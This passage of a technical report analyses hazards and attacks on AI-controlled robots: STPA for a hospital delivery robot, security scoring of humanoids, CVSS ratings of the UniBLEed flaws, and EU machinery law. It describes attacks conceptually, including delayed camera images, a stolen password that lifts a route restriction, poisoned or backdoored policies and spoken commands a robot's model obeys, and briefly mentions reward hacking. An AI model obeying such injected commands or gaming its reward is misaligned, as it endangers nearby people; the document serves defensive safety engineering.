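Kou and colleagues also analyse the work done before a system goes into service. In a desk study of a motorway driving system, they drew controllers for planning the training scenes, preparing the data, training the model and verifying it. For the delivery robot, the analysis would also cover unsafe actions such as releasing weights trained only on recordings from the day shift.

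### Unsafe braking commands

The analysts consider every control action in the diagram. The table shows the result for one of them, the policy's command to brake.

| How the command goes wrong | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The robot drives on while a person is within stopping distance | H1 |
| Given in the wrong place | The robot stops across a fire exit | H2 |
| Mistimed | The robot starts braking after a person is already within stopping distance | H1 |
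| Ended too soon | The robot sets off again while the person is still in front of it | H1 |
| Held too long | The robot stays in a lift doorway after the person has left | H2 |

Stopping is dangerous in two of the five rows, so an emergency stop is not the right response to every problem.

Rismani and colleagues describe each unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the action, how it goes wrong, the context and the hazard. In the first row, the navigation policy does not send the braking command while a person is within stopping distance, which creates H1. The context matters most, because the robot should keep driving if the corridor is empty.

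### Four ways the robot could drive on

A fault is the simplest cause. The camera's software freezes, and the policy keeps receiving the last image, which shows an empty corridor. The policy would have braked if it had received a current image.

A learning failure can cause the same movement even when all the equipment works. A patient has fallen and is lying beside a laundry trolley. The images are sharp and current, but the training recordings only showed people standing, walking or sitting in wheelchairs. The policy responds to the patient as it would to a heap of linen at the side of the corridor, and steers the robot past too closely.

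An attacker with access to the robot's internal network floods it with messages, which delays the camera images by half a second. The policy brakes correctly for the scene in those images, but the robot is already closer to the person than they show.

An attack can also exploit a learning failure. Suppose the manufacturer knows that the policy often fails to detect people in a glass-walled corridor when the sun is low. Retraining has not solved the problem, so the fleet server's timetable keeps the robot out of that corridor in the late afternoon. An intruder steals a ward clerk's password, removes the restriction and orders an ordinary delivery through the corridor at four o'clock.

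The safety team had accepted the policy's weakness because of the timetable. The security team had given the clerk's account a low priority because it could only change delivery times and destinations. Together, these judgements leave people in the corridor unprotected, even though no part of the robot has failed, every message comes from a valid account, and the robot is allowed to visit the destination.

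STPA can expose this combination because the timetable is a control action. The analysts would ask when the server should not send the robot into the glass corridor, and they would find the answer in the safety team's own test results. The manufacturer could then store the restriction on the robot and require a second person's approval to change it. The scenario is invented, and nobody has reported such an attack. The experiments in earlier sections demonstrated late data, forged messages and misled models separately.

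### From stopping distance to a testable requirement

Suppose the robot travels at v = 1.2 metres per second, takes t = 0.3 seconds to react and slows down at a = 1.0 metre per second squared. If the latest image is A seconds old, the distance between the place where the camera took it and the place where the robot stops is

d = v(A + t) + v²/(2a)

With a fresh image, A is zero and the distance is 0.36 + 0.72 = 1.08 metres. If the image is 0.5 seconds old, the robot has travelled another 0.60 metres, so the total is 1.68 metres.

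A robot whose policy brakes when a person is 1.3 metres away would therefore stop 22 centimetres short of the person if its images were current. With images half a second old, it would hit the person at about 0.87 metres per second, almost three-quarters of its full speed.

Hospital floors are sometimes wet. If a wet floor limits the robot's braking to 0.6 metres per second squared, its stopping distances are longer.

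| Floor | Fresh images | Images 0.5 s old |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1.08 m | 1.68 m |
| Wet | 1.56 m | 2.16 m |

A cautious manufacturer might make the robot brake for anyone within 1.8 metres. The safety team tests it on a wet floor with no image delay, and it stops in 1.56 metres. The security team delays the images on a dry floor, and it stops in 1.68 metres. The robot passes both tests, but if somebody delayed the images while the floor was wet, it would take 2.16 metres to stop, which is 36 centimetres too far.

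Solving the equation for a wet floor and a distance of 1.8 metres gives a maximum image age of 0.2 seconds. Setting the limit at 0.1 seconds reduces the stopping distance to 1.68 metres and leaves 12 centimetres for measurement errors. The analysts can now write a requirement:

*At speeds up to 1.2 metres per second, the drive controller must start an emergency stop if the latest image shows a person within 1.8 metres or is more than 0.1 seconds old. The robot must stop within 1.68 metres of where the camera took that image, fully loaded and on a wet floor, whatever the policy or fleet server commands.*

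A tester can check this by freezing the images, delaying them by different amounts and replaying old ones with new timestamps, then measuring where the robot stops. The replay test matters because an intruder with root access to the main computer could label old images as new. To pass this test, the drive controller needs either timestamps it can verify or its own sensor.

This requirement covers the frozen camera and the flooded network, but not the patient on the floor or the glass corridor, where the images are current but the policy misses the person. For those cases, the drive controller needs a separate distance sensor and has to brake for any object, whether or not the policy recognises it as a person. The sensor must also detect someone lying down and work in low sun. A robot that kept 1.8 metres from every object could never enter a lift, so the distance would have to depend on speed.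 At 0.3 metres per second, the robot can stop on a wet floor in about 20 centimetres, even if the measurement is 0.1 seconds old.

The calculation also assumes that the person stands still. On a dry floor with fresh images, the robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.1 metres in that time. The robot would have to start braking 3.18 metres away to stop before the two meet. Slowing down earlier in busy corridors would be more practical than an emergency stop at that distance.

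An intruder who can delay the images can now make the robot stop wherever they choose, including across a fire exit. A stop is usually less dangerous than a collision, but it is still hazard H2 and needs its own requirement. One such requirement could be that staff can release the brakes and push the robot aside.

### Failure tables, threat ratings and trees

Safety engineers have long used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists how each part can fail and what happens next. Failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) adds vulnerabilities and attacks to the same table. For the delivery robot's camera link, one row could describe a loose cable and the next an intruder who delays the images. Both problems leave the robot acting on old images, so safety and security teams can see that a check on image age would protect against both.

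IMECA (Intrusion Modes and Effects Criticality Analysis) is a similar table for intrusions. In *Combining Experimental and Analytical Methods for Penetration Testing of AI-Powered Robotic Systems*, Abakumov and Kharchenko score each intrusion by its likelihood, severity and how easy it is to detect. They combine the table with penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Testers can then drop the least critical scenarios and estimate the effect of a flaw without exploiting it.

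This saves time, but it can go wrong when the effect depends on a learned policy. A tester who didn't know about the glass corridor would probably rate the clerk's account as harmless and remove it from the test. Failure tables also tend to cover one fault or intrusion at a time, and no component fails in the corridor attack.

SAHARA, developed for cars, adds security threats to the standard automotive hazard analysis. Analysts rate the resources and knowledge an attacker would need and how serious the result could be. They then include threats that might affect safety in the safety analysis. They would easily identify a flooded network as such a threat, but would see that the clerk's password is relevant to safety only if they already knew that the policy fails in low sun.

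An attack–fault tree starts from one unwanted event and branches into the accidents and attacks that could cause it. Some branches can cause the event alone, and others only in combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy misses a person in 1 of 100 encounters and a separate stopping system fails in 1 of 1,000. If these failures are independent, both occur in 1 of 100,000 encounters. Suppose also that both systems run on one computer, and that an intruder has disabled them in 1 of 10,000 encounters. The total is 0.00001 + 0.0001 = 0.00011, which is 11 times the figure without the intruder. Adding another safeguard to the same computer would reduce this total only slightly, because an intruder could disable that safeguard too.

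| Method | Starting point | Best use for the delivery robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA with STPA-Sec | Losses and control actions | Finding dangerous combinations of working parts | Slow, and does not rank the results |
| FMVEA and IMECA | Parts, failures and intrusions | Checking every component | Tend to treat causes one at a time |
| SAHARA | Hazards and types of threat | Sorting threats early in the design | May miss threats that depend on a weakness in the policy |
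| Attack–fault tree | One unwanted event | Showing which causes must coincide | Someone must already have identified the event |

A manufacturer could combine these methods, using STPA to find the unsafe actions, fault trees to analyse the few that could injure someone, and an FMEA table to check for overlooked parts. Doing all of this for every hazard would be expensive. Kou and colleagues rate the cost of FMEA and fault trees as low and that of STPA as high. They also rate STPA as strong at analysing interactions between components and the older methods as weak. These ratings are their own judgements, and they give their extended version of STPA the highest or joint highest rating for every capability.

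### Trials on a clinical robot and on AI systems

The closest real example to the hospital robot is MammoBot, a prototype with two arms that supports patients who cannot hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) mapped the procedure with clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives. They then used the five guide words of the SHARD method to examine what would happen if a robot's action were omitted, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. They used STPA to study unsafe actions that arise when people interact with the robot.

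Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misunderstandings about what the robot was doing, rather than broken parts. The team turned these hazards into requirements that make the robot rely less on people acting at exactly the right moment. Stefanakos and colleagues gave SHARD and STPA different tasks, so the results do not show which method finds more hazards. MammoBot was also not an accident study, so nobody knows how many of the hazards would have injured a patient.

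The analysis covered technical deviations and interactions with users, but an analyst could also use the same guide words to ask about attacks. An image can be late because the computer is slow or because an intruder delayed it. MammoBot stops when a patient or radiographer says "stop", and an analyst could ask what would happen if the word came from a visitor or a recording.

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems, none of them a robot, and reported how they gathered the information:

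| System | Information gathering |
|---|---|
| A model that warns of sepsis in premature babies | One preliminary meeting, with a published paper as the main reference |
| A learned policy that sets insulin doses | Monthly meetings for eight months with two researchers |
| Image generators that artists use for storyboards | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |

The insulin system is the most similar to the delivery robot because its learned policy also acts without a person approving each decision. Eight months of meetings would be a large commitment for a small manufacturer, but the team adapted its approach to the time, data and experts available, and other analysts might need less time for a similar system. Rismani and colleagues concluded that the steps of STPA work for AI but need adjustments for opaque models, autonomous behaviour and complex outputs.

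Kou and colleagues found unsafe actions in data collection and training, and claim that ordinary STPA would have missed most of them. This is plausible, since analysts usually apply STPA to systems in operation, but it is a judgement that Kou and colleagues did not test against the results of a team using ordinary STPA.

The evidence for IMECA on robots is weaker still. Abakumov and Kharchenko compared four combinations of penetration testing with other methods, using a general diagram of an industrial robot. They scored each combination from −2 to 2 on completeness, trustworthiness, time and cost. The combination with IMECA had the highest total, 2 points against 1, 1 and 0. It scored at least as well as the others on every measure, so changing the weights could not put another combination ahead. But the researchers assigned the scores themselves, and they acknowledge that the result needs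 confirmation on a real robot or an emulator.

Each of these studies describes work by a single team, so none shows how much independent analysts would agree. Researchers could measure this by giving the same design to two teams. For example, one team might find 40 causes of unsafe actions and the other 30, with 20 in common, so together they would have found 50. If the teams worked independently and every cause was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, leaving about 10 that neither team found. The true total would probably be higher, because teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

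Abakumov and Kharchenko describe another check, in which developers plant known faults or vulnerabilities before a penetration test and count how many the testers find. Researchers could adapt this to hazard analysis by adding ten known dangerous combinations to a design and counting how many the analysts find. Planting faults in a working robot can make it move unexpectedly, so any follow-up test on a physical robot should be run in a simulator first.

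### Deciding without a reliable attack probability

Any estimate of how often someone will attack a hospital robot is largely a guess. The IEC standard nevertheless requires assessors to determine a likelihood for each threat, and its annex includes sample tables for combining likelihood with severity. If the true likelihood could be anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 a year, an assessor can justify almost any row in those tables.

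STPA avoids much of this problem because analysts can identify an unsafe action and write a requirement without estimating how often that action will occur. The 0.1-second limit on image age comes from the robot's speed and brakes, and would be the same if attacks were ten times as common. But a hospital cannot afford every safeguard, so somebody still has to decide which ones to buy.

As in the calculation at the start, the hospital often needs to know only whether the probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose a separate distance sensor costs $800 over the robot's lifetime and would prevent a collision whose total cost, including the injury, the hospital puts at $200,000. The sensor is worth buying if it would prevent such a collision in more than 1 of 250 robots. These figures are invented, but a hospital could obtain its own. The same sensor protects against collisions caused by frozen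 cameras, failures to detect patients, and some attacks. If it would prevent accidental collisions in more than 1 of 250 robots, the hospital can justify buying it without estimating the probability of an attack.

The objection still applies to safeguards that only help against attacks, such as a second person's approval for timetable changes. For these, the analysts can compare what each attack would require. Anyone who can obtain a clerk's password could attempt the glass corridor attack, whereas replacing the robot's weights through the update service might require a signing key and detailed knowledge of the policy. The analysts can use this comparison to decide what to work on first, but not to estimate how likely an attack is, and the order may change if AI tools make the difficult attacks easier.

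### Keeping the analysis valid after retraining

Retraining can make part of the analysis out of date. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement moves a model away from the behaviour that engineers have tested. It also explains why developers cannot test only the part they changed, even though they can usually check each safety measure separately in an ordinary program. Extra training data that fixes one problem can affect how a learned model handles another. For example, recordings of patients on the floor might help the delivery robot recognise them but make it worse at noticing people behind trolleys.

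The update would not change the losses or hazards, and it would change the control diagram only if it added a connection or function. Driving on while a person is within stopping distance remains unsafe, however the developers train the policy. They would have to review the causes related to learning and any restriction that depends on earlier test results, such as the timetable for the glass corridor.

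The time needed for retesting depends on how much of the safety case relies on the policy. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would require 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 hours per release at two minutes each. Testing the stopping requirement would take 160 runs, or a little over five hours, to cover four image delays, two floors and two loads with ten repetitions of each combination. If an update changes only the policy's weights, and the drive controller and its sensor work independently of them, a small sample of those 160 runs may be enough.

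The drive controller also has to enforce the speed limit. If a retrained policy could drive the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the stopping distance on a wet floor with images 0.1 seconds old would rise from 1.68 to about 2.48 metres, so the old requirement would no longer protect a person 1.8 metres away. If the controller holds the limit at 1.2 metres per second, the developers can release new weights without repeating this part of the calculation.

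Security updates create the opposite pressure, because a manufacturer may want to fix a flaw within days, before the safety team has finished its tests. Keeping security fixes separate from new weights would help, since the policy's behaviour would then change only if the fix altered its inputs or their timing. Both teams can check the timing against the limit on image age. If encrypting the camera images takes 20 milliseconds, it uses a fifth of the 0.1 seconds allowed, and the security team can measure this delay before the update reaches the hospital.

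## Scoring a humanoid's security: Pepper, G1 EDU and Digit

A hazard analysis like the one for the hospital robot produces a list of requirements, but buyers and manufacturers often want a number to compare robots or decide which flaw to repair first. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*, a 2025 review by Surve and colleagues, proposed a score for whole humanoids, called RISK-MAP, and applied it to Pepper, G1 EDU and Digit. Most catalogues score single flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

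### Seven layers, 39 attacks and 35 defences

The researchers found 530 papers in four academic databases and kept 89 after screening. They drew 39 attacks and 35 defences from these papers and sorted them into seven layers of a humanoid.

| Layer | What it covers | Attacks | Defences | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Motors, power, hardware | 5 | 5 | Replacing firmware through a debug port |
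| Sensing and perception | Turning signals into data | 5 | 5 | False lidar echoes |
| Data processing | State estimates and control timing | 4 | 4 | Delaying the balance loop |
| Middleware | Messages between programs | 4 | 4 | Replaying old messages |
| Decision-making | Planning and learned policies | 11 | 7 | Poisoning a model |
| Application | Task scripts, interfaces, updates | 5 | 5 | Using an interface that has no login |
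| Social interface | Speech, gestures, faces | 5 | 5 | Voice commands that people cannot hear |

### Working out a score

Each attack i gets a likelihood λ_i and an impact ι_i, both between 0 and 1. An impact of 0.8 means danger to people or property, and 1.0 means a catastrophe. The attack's severity is its likelihood times its impact, ω_i = λ_i × ι_i, or zero if the attack cannot apply to the robot.

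The assessors then grade each defence j in steps of 0.25. The grade γ_ij is how well the defence could stop attack i when properly installed, and μ_j is how completely this robot has it. The product, ε_ij = γ_ij × μ_j, is the effective coverage. All the defences together cover attack i by

κ_i = 1 − (1 − ε_i1)(1 − ε_i2)…(1 − ε_i35)

and the robot's score is the average coverage, weighted by severity:

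Score = 100 × Σ ω_i κ_i / Σ ω_i

The paper doesn't include the values in its matrix of 39 attacks and 35 defences, so the numbers in this example are invented. In one cell, the attack is replaying messages and the defence is checking that each message is fresh. The check is strong (0.75), but the robot has it only on some channels (0.5), so its effective coverage is 0.375. The robot also has full message authentication, which does little against genuine messages sent twice, so its coverage is 0.25. Together, the two defences cover 1 − 0.625 × 0.75, or 53 percent, of the attack.

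Each layer also gets a score from 0 to 5, calculated the same way but counting only that layer's defences. Here is the middleware layer of an imaginary robot with those two defences and only three possible attacks.

| Attack | Severity | Coverage by middleware defences | Severity × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged messages | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Replayed messages | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
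| Poisoned model | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.24 | | 0.69 |

The layer scores 5 × 0.69 / 1.24, or 2.8. Installing the freshness check everywhere would raise this only to 3.2, because no middleware defence in the example can detect a poisoned model. A layer's score therefore measures how much its defences contribute against all attacks on the robot, not how well the layer itself is protected. Surve and colleagues report that the physical layer is consistently weak. This may be partly because secure hardware can do little about a spoken command.

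### What the three scores are based on

| Robot | Score | Relative strength | Main weaknesses listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 79.5% ± 3.2 | Decision-making | Reward hacking, interference with timing |
| G1 EDU | 48.9% ± 4.1 | Application | Unauthorised use of interfaces, tampering while running, threats to models |
| Pepper | 39.9% ± 2.8 | Application | Replayed messages, flooding, buffer manipulation |

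Digit is a two-legged warehouse robot made by Agility Robotics, and Pepper is SoftBank's wheeled robot for greeting and talking to people. Surve and colleagues scored these two and the G1 EDU from datasheets, official documentation and a standard deployment scenario. They did not attack any of the robots.

Other researchers, however, had attacked Pepper and found that it sent camera and audio recordings over Wi-Fi unencrypted, and that anyone could use its programming interface without a login to switch off safety functions. Five of the 39 attack descriptions cite experiments on Pepper, and none cite experiments on Digit or the G1. Digit's score mostly reflects claims in its documents, though it may well be the best protected of the three.

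This problem is even clearer in Sabouri's survey of four-legged robots, which deducts 3 points for each critical CVE, 2 for each high one and 1 for each medium one. A robot that nobody has examined loses no points, so a manufacturer that invites researchers to examine its robots can expect a lower score.

Surve and colleagues warn that a simple robot can score higher than a capable one because it lacks parts that attackers target. In the imaginary robot above, deleting the learned model raises the overall coverage from 56 to 67 percent without improving any defence. The percentage also doesn't show how much danger remains. If one robot faces attacks with a total severity of 10 and covers 80 percent of it, 2 units remain. A simpler robot that faces 3 units and covers half has 1.5 left, yet it scores 30 points lower.

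### What the Monte Carlo check leaves out

The assessors filled in 1,365 matrix cells, 78 likelihoods and impacts, and 35 installation grades for each robot. To see how much errors in these judgements matter, they recalculated the scores 1,000 times, each time changing the inputs at random by up to 25 percent. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produced the margins of 2.8 to 4.1 points.

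Narrow margins were to be expected because random errors in so many inputs largely cancel out, but a bias shared by all the inputs could shift a score well beyond its margin. If each attack on Digit met three equally good defences, and the documents overstated all of them by a quarter, Digit's score would fall from 79.5 to about 67. That drop is four times the published margin, though Digit would still score higher than the G1.

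The 25 percent range is also smaller than an ordinary disagreement between assessors. If one grades a defence at 0.50 and another at 0.75, the second grade is 50 percent higher. An input of zero stays at zero in all 1,000 runs, so the simulation cannot reveal an attack that the assessors wrongly ruled out.

The choice of weights can matter as much as the inputs. Sabouri gave Ghost Robotics and Unitree the same composite score, 2.2, when he weighted five aspects of security equally. When he gave more weight to safety, Ghost's score fell to 1.4 because its authentication was so poor.

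RISK-MAP also treats defences as independent, so it overrates large numbers of weak ones. A defence with limited effect (0.25) and major gaps in how it is installed (0.25) covers about 6 percent of an attack. Under the formula, ten such defences cover 48 percent, almost exactly the G1's overall score. If all ten run on one computer that an intruder controls, the real coverage could be close to zero, as with the delivery robot's safeguards.

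### Learned models and chains of attacks

Most of the attacks on learned models are in the decision-making layer. They include misleading images, small disturbances timed to upset a walking policy, poisoned training, and backdoors in models from other suppliers. The last two entries cite the same experiment on a robot arm, so that experiment counts twice in the average.

Prompt injection has no row of its own. The nearest entries cover ultrasonic commands and commands hidden in music, which the microphone must pick up without people nearby noticing. BT6 and DARKNAVY spoke ordinary sentences aloud, and the robot's model treated the speaker as authorized to give orders. An assessor could extend an existing row to cover this, but filtering out ultrasound would not have stopped either team.

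Reward hacking, listed as one of Digit's main weaknesses, is a learning failure rather than an attack. It happens when a model finds an unintended way to earn its training reward, for instance by spinning beside its charging dock because the developers rewarded activity there. The table has no row for other learning failures, such as not recognising a patient on the floor.

RISK-MAP also assigns an attack the same impact for every robot to which it applies. Given the same forged camera image, one robot's policy might stop it while another's drives it into somebody. RISK-MAP can record this difference only indirectly, by giving the robot that stops a better grade for a defence such as adversarial training. The matrix therefore has no direct way to record a test of how a robot's own policy behaves under attack, and an assessor needs such a test to recognise compounding.

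The score misses combinations of attacks for a similar reason. It adds up attacks one by one, so a chain can never score worse than its parts. When Shi and colleagues tested ANYmal, none of three small disturbances could topple it alone, but any two together could. A matrix would give each disturbance a low impact and would not raise the total for the pairs.

Surve and colleagues examine chains in an appendix, with a separate measure called Cascade Residual Risk. They estimate how easily problems spread between each pair of layers, giving 60 percent of the weight to the robot's design and 40 percent to empirical evidence. They lower the estimate if there are safeguards between the layers. For a path through three layers, they multiply together the estimates for the two links, the attack's weight, and the share of protection missing in each layer.

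The most serious path they quote for Digit, from data processing through decision-making to the application layer, has a risk of 0.113. Pepper's, from sensing through data processing to decision-making, has a risk of 0.078. Digit's path risk is therefore higher, even though its overall score of 79.5 percent is by far the best. The comparison is rough because the attacks on the two paths may have different weights, but a buyer who saw only the overall score would not know to ask about the path risk.

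They also tried paths with one more link and found that the most dangerous paths stayed the same. That was likely because each extra link multiplies the result by a number no greater than 1, even though in a real intrusion the extra link may be the one that reaches the motors.

### Whether the G1's result pointed to UniBLEed

Laflamme published the UniBLEed flaws a year after the G1 received its score, so they are a small test of the method. "Unauthorised use of interfaces" accurately describes part of the route through chat_go, because the bridge into the middleware did not check who was sending messages.

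The match is weaker elsewhere. The catalogue has a row for memory errors such as the buffer overflow in the Bluetooth route, but the summary lists them as a weakness of Pepper, not of the G1. None of the attacks or defences covers setting up a robot over Bluetooth. No row describes a cloud service that correctly identifies a customer and then gives them the key to somebody else's robot. The summary also lists the application layer as the G1's relative strength, although chat_go's upload function is part of that layer.

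A manufacturer that acted on the result might have checked its interfaces and found the bridge. But the paper gives the same warning about Pepper, and it probably applies to most robots sold today. A fair test would cover many robots and count how often flaws found later matched each robot's own list rather than another robot's.

UniBLEed gave anyone in Bluetooth range root access to the computer that runs the G1's legs, but learning about it might hardly have changed the robot's score. If all 39 attacks had equal severity, and the discovery reduced the coverage of one from 50 percent to zero, the score would fall from 48.9 to 47.6, which is well within the margin of 4.1 points.

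### CVE-2026-76640: 7.7 out of 10

CVSS scores the flaw instead of the robot. An analyst chooses a value for each of several properties and writes them as a string called a vector, from which a formula or table gives a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit organisation of computer security teams, maintains the system and released version 4.0 in November 2023. For UniBLEed's Bluetooth flaw, VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives a score of 7.7 and a vector that starts with AV:A/AC:H. The full vector has these values:

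| Property | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Adjacent | The attacker is in radio range or on the same local network |
| Attack complexity (AC) | High | The attacker must defeat a protection or obtain a secret |
| Attack requirements (AT) | None | No unusual conditions are necessary |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | The attacker needs no existing access |
| User interaction (UI) | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
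| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) | High | The attacker can read, alter and disable it |
| The same for subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | None | Nothing else suffers |

Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), accounts that anyone can open generally do not count as privileges, which is why the entry lists none as required even though Laflamme used an account on Unitree's cloud. The robot's own key fits the standard's definition of high complexity, which covers secrets that an attacker has to obtain again for each target.

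The "None" in the table's last row is much harder to accept. FIRST's definition of a subsequent system includes human safety, so the rating means that taking over a 41-kilogram walking machine has no consequences for the people around it. FIRST asks analysts to assume a reasonable worst case in the basic score, and DARKNAVY had already made a hijacked Unitree humanoid rush at a reporter. Laflamme had also shown how one compromised G1 could attack another, as Paganini reported. An analyst could still argue that the motors are part of the vulnerable system, and that Laflamme's demonstration ended at root access. FIRST also asks analysts to record only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve.

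The older version 3 scores show how little the physical consequences count. They add an exploitability figure to an impact figure and round up to one decimal place:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0.56 when high. Both UniBLEed flaws therefore have an impact score of 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.9. An adjacent attack is worth 0.62, requiring no privileges is worth 0.85, and requiring no action by another user is also worth 0.85. The Bluetooth flaw has high complexity, worth 0.44, giving an exploitability score of 1.6 and a total of 7.5. The chat_go flaw has low complexity, worth 0.77, giving an exploitability score of 2.8 and a total of 8.8. These totals match INCIBE's catalogue, which also lists a score of 8.7 for the chat_go flaw under version 4.0.

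The calculation is the same whether the computer controls a printer or a robot's legs. If an analyst using version 3 recorded that the Bluetooth flaw also affects something beyond the robot's computer, the score would rise from 7.5 to 8.3 but stay in the "high" band.

### CVSS's two places for safety

Version 4.0 has an optional Safety metric. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists the metric's possible values as "Present", "Negligible" and "Not Defined". "Present" covers consequences that IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, classes as marginal, critical or catastrophic. The metric belongs to a supplemental group that never changes the score. Marking CVE-2026-76640 "Present" would warn readers, but its score would remain 7.7.

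Safety can affect the score in one other place, when users adapt the vector to their own surroundings. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* describes a Safety value for flaws that could predictably injure someone. A hospital could set this value for its own robot, but a family that owns a humanoid is unlikely to. Public catalogues normally give only the basic score, so the warning depends on the owner knowing the option exists.

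A yes-or-no flag also puts very different machines in the same category. The scale in CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* has separate grades based on physical harm, whether the operator can still act, and whether the whole machine is lost. The top grade is for an event that kills several people. An analyst could use the scale to distinguish a vacuum that trips somebody from a humanoid that falls on them.

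### The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System

Robot security researchers complained about CVSS long before version 4.0. Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues proposed a Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (2018). Most of them worked for Alias Robotics, which had a commercial interest in such assessments, but readers can check their examples by hand.

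One example is a plug-in device for cars that accepts commands over Wi-Fi and has the default password "password". An attacker could use it to make a car crash. The flaw scores 7.6 under CVSS version 3, or 8.8 if the analyst records effects beyond the device. The researchers consider a difference of 1.2 points far too small when people could die. Their complaint is fair, although the scale ends at 10, so no flaw could score much above 8.8.

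Their objection to the way CVSS treats physical access is stronger. CVSS weights an attack that requires touching the machine at only 0.2, compared with 0.85 for one across the internet, because servers usually stand in locked rooms, but a robot in a shopping centre is within the public's reach. In another of their examples, a flaw that lets strangers control Robotis robots over a network scores 9.1, or "critical". If the same flaw were in a socket on the robot's back, it would score 6.1, or "medium", even if hundreds of people walked past it every day.

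RVSS would distinguish several levels of physical access, and a robot's internal network from its external one. It would also add the time since a flaw was first reported and count safety as part of the impact, so that it affects the score. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues note that safety has to be judged separately for each robot. CVSS scores as commonly published don't do this. INCIBE's entry for UniPwn, for example, gives a single score of 7.3 for two robot dogs and two humanoids.

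An RVSS safety rating would still be an analyst's estimate of what could happen after a successful attack. For a robot with a learned policy, making that estimate requires the kind of test that neither RISK-MAP nor CVSS includes. The public entries for UniBLEed use CVSS, eight years after RVSS was proposed.

### Ordering repairs, comparing robots and estimating injuries

Scores are most useful for deciding what to repair first on one robot, because every option then shares many of the doubtful assumptions. In the imaginary robot above, completing the freshness check would add 9 points to the overall score. A fingerprint check that caught three-quarters of poisoned models would add 12, so the manufacturer should probably do that first. Its estimate of how likely poisoning is may be wrong, so it can change that number and see whether the order reverses.

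CVSS ranks the chat_go flaw (8.7) above the Bluetooth flaw (7.7). That order is sensible for many owners, but CVSS classes both flaws as "adjacent", even though getting within Bluetooth range is much easier than getting onto a well-protected local network. An owner who has secured the robot's Wi-Fi and takes it to trade fairs might reasonably reverse the order. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that users add such information about their own circumstances.

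Comparing products by their RISK-MAP scores is reasonable if the robots have similar abilities, the same people score them, and the scores rest on the same kind of evidence. Digit and Pepper fail at least the first condition. Buyers could ask manufacturers to publish the completed matrix, then pay a tester to check the few grades that contribute most to the difference in scores.

Neither score gives the chance that a robot will injure someone in a given year. FIRST has stated since 2019, according to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), that CVSS measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". RISK-MAP does include a likelihood, but no period of time goes with it, so 0.5 could refer to a year or to the robot's whole life. An estimate of injuries from attacks would need four quantities:

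P(injury) = P(attack) × P(dangerous movement, given the attack) × P(someone within reach, given the movement) × P(injury, given all of these)

The third quantity might be near zero for a G1 behind a laboratory fence and near 1 for the same model in a crowded shop. The second can change with every policy update, while both published scores stay the same.

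## Legal tests: the EU's product rules and the US import restrictions

The law, not a security score, determines whether a company may sell a robot. The EU and the US both restrict sales, but they apply different tests. This section compares them using a hypothetical German company that builds a 45-kilogram humanoid for shops and warehouses and puts it on sale in the EU in February 2027. One learned policy keeps the robot balanced as it walks, and another recognises people and stops the robot before it reaches them. In January 2028 the company sends every robot new model weights that raise its walking speed from 0.8 to 1.5 metres per second.

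### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, so the humanoid has to comply from its first sale. The directive it replaces did not mention attackers, but the new requirements mention them in two places.

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III covers protection against corruption. Connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer has to identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The robot has to collect evidence of any intervention in that software. For this humanoid, the protected data would surely include the weights of the policy that makes it stop for people.

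Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where the risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that would lead to a hazardous situation. The Regulation doesn't define which attempts are foreseeable, but after UniPwn a manufacturer could hardly argue that a Bluetooth attack on a humanoid was unforeseeable. The same section requires systems with "self-evolving behaviour" to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, record data on safety-related decisions, and allow correction at all times.

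Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves, but a notified body must examine machine-learning systems that have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour and perform a safety function. A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has designated to carry out these assessments. Stopping for people is clearly a safety function. Balance is harder to classify. The argument for including it is good, because a fall can injure somebody, but a manufacturer could reply that balancing is simply how the robot moves.

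It is also unclear whether a policy evolves by itself if its weights stay fixed between updates, because the Regulation doesn't define the term. On a narrow reading, only a robot that keeps learning in the customer's shop needs the independent check, so this humanoid wouldn't need it. On a broad reading, any safety function produced by training needs the check. A company could avoid the dispute by using a separate controller with fixed rules to stop the robot, which would also be safer.

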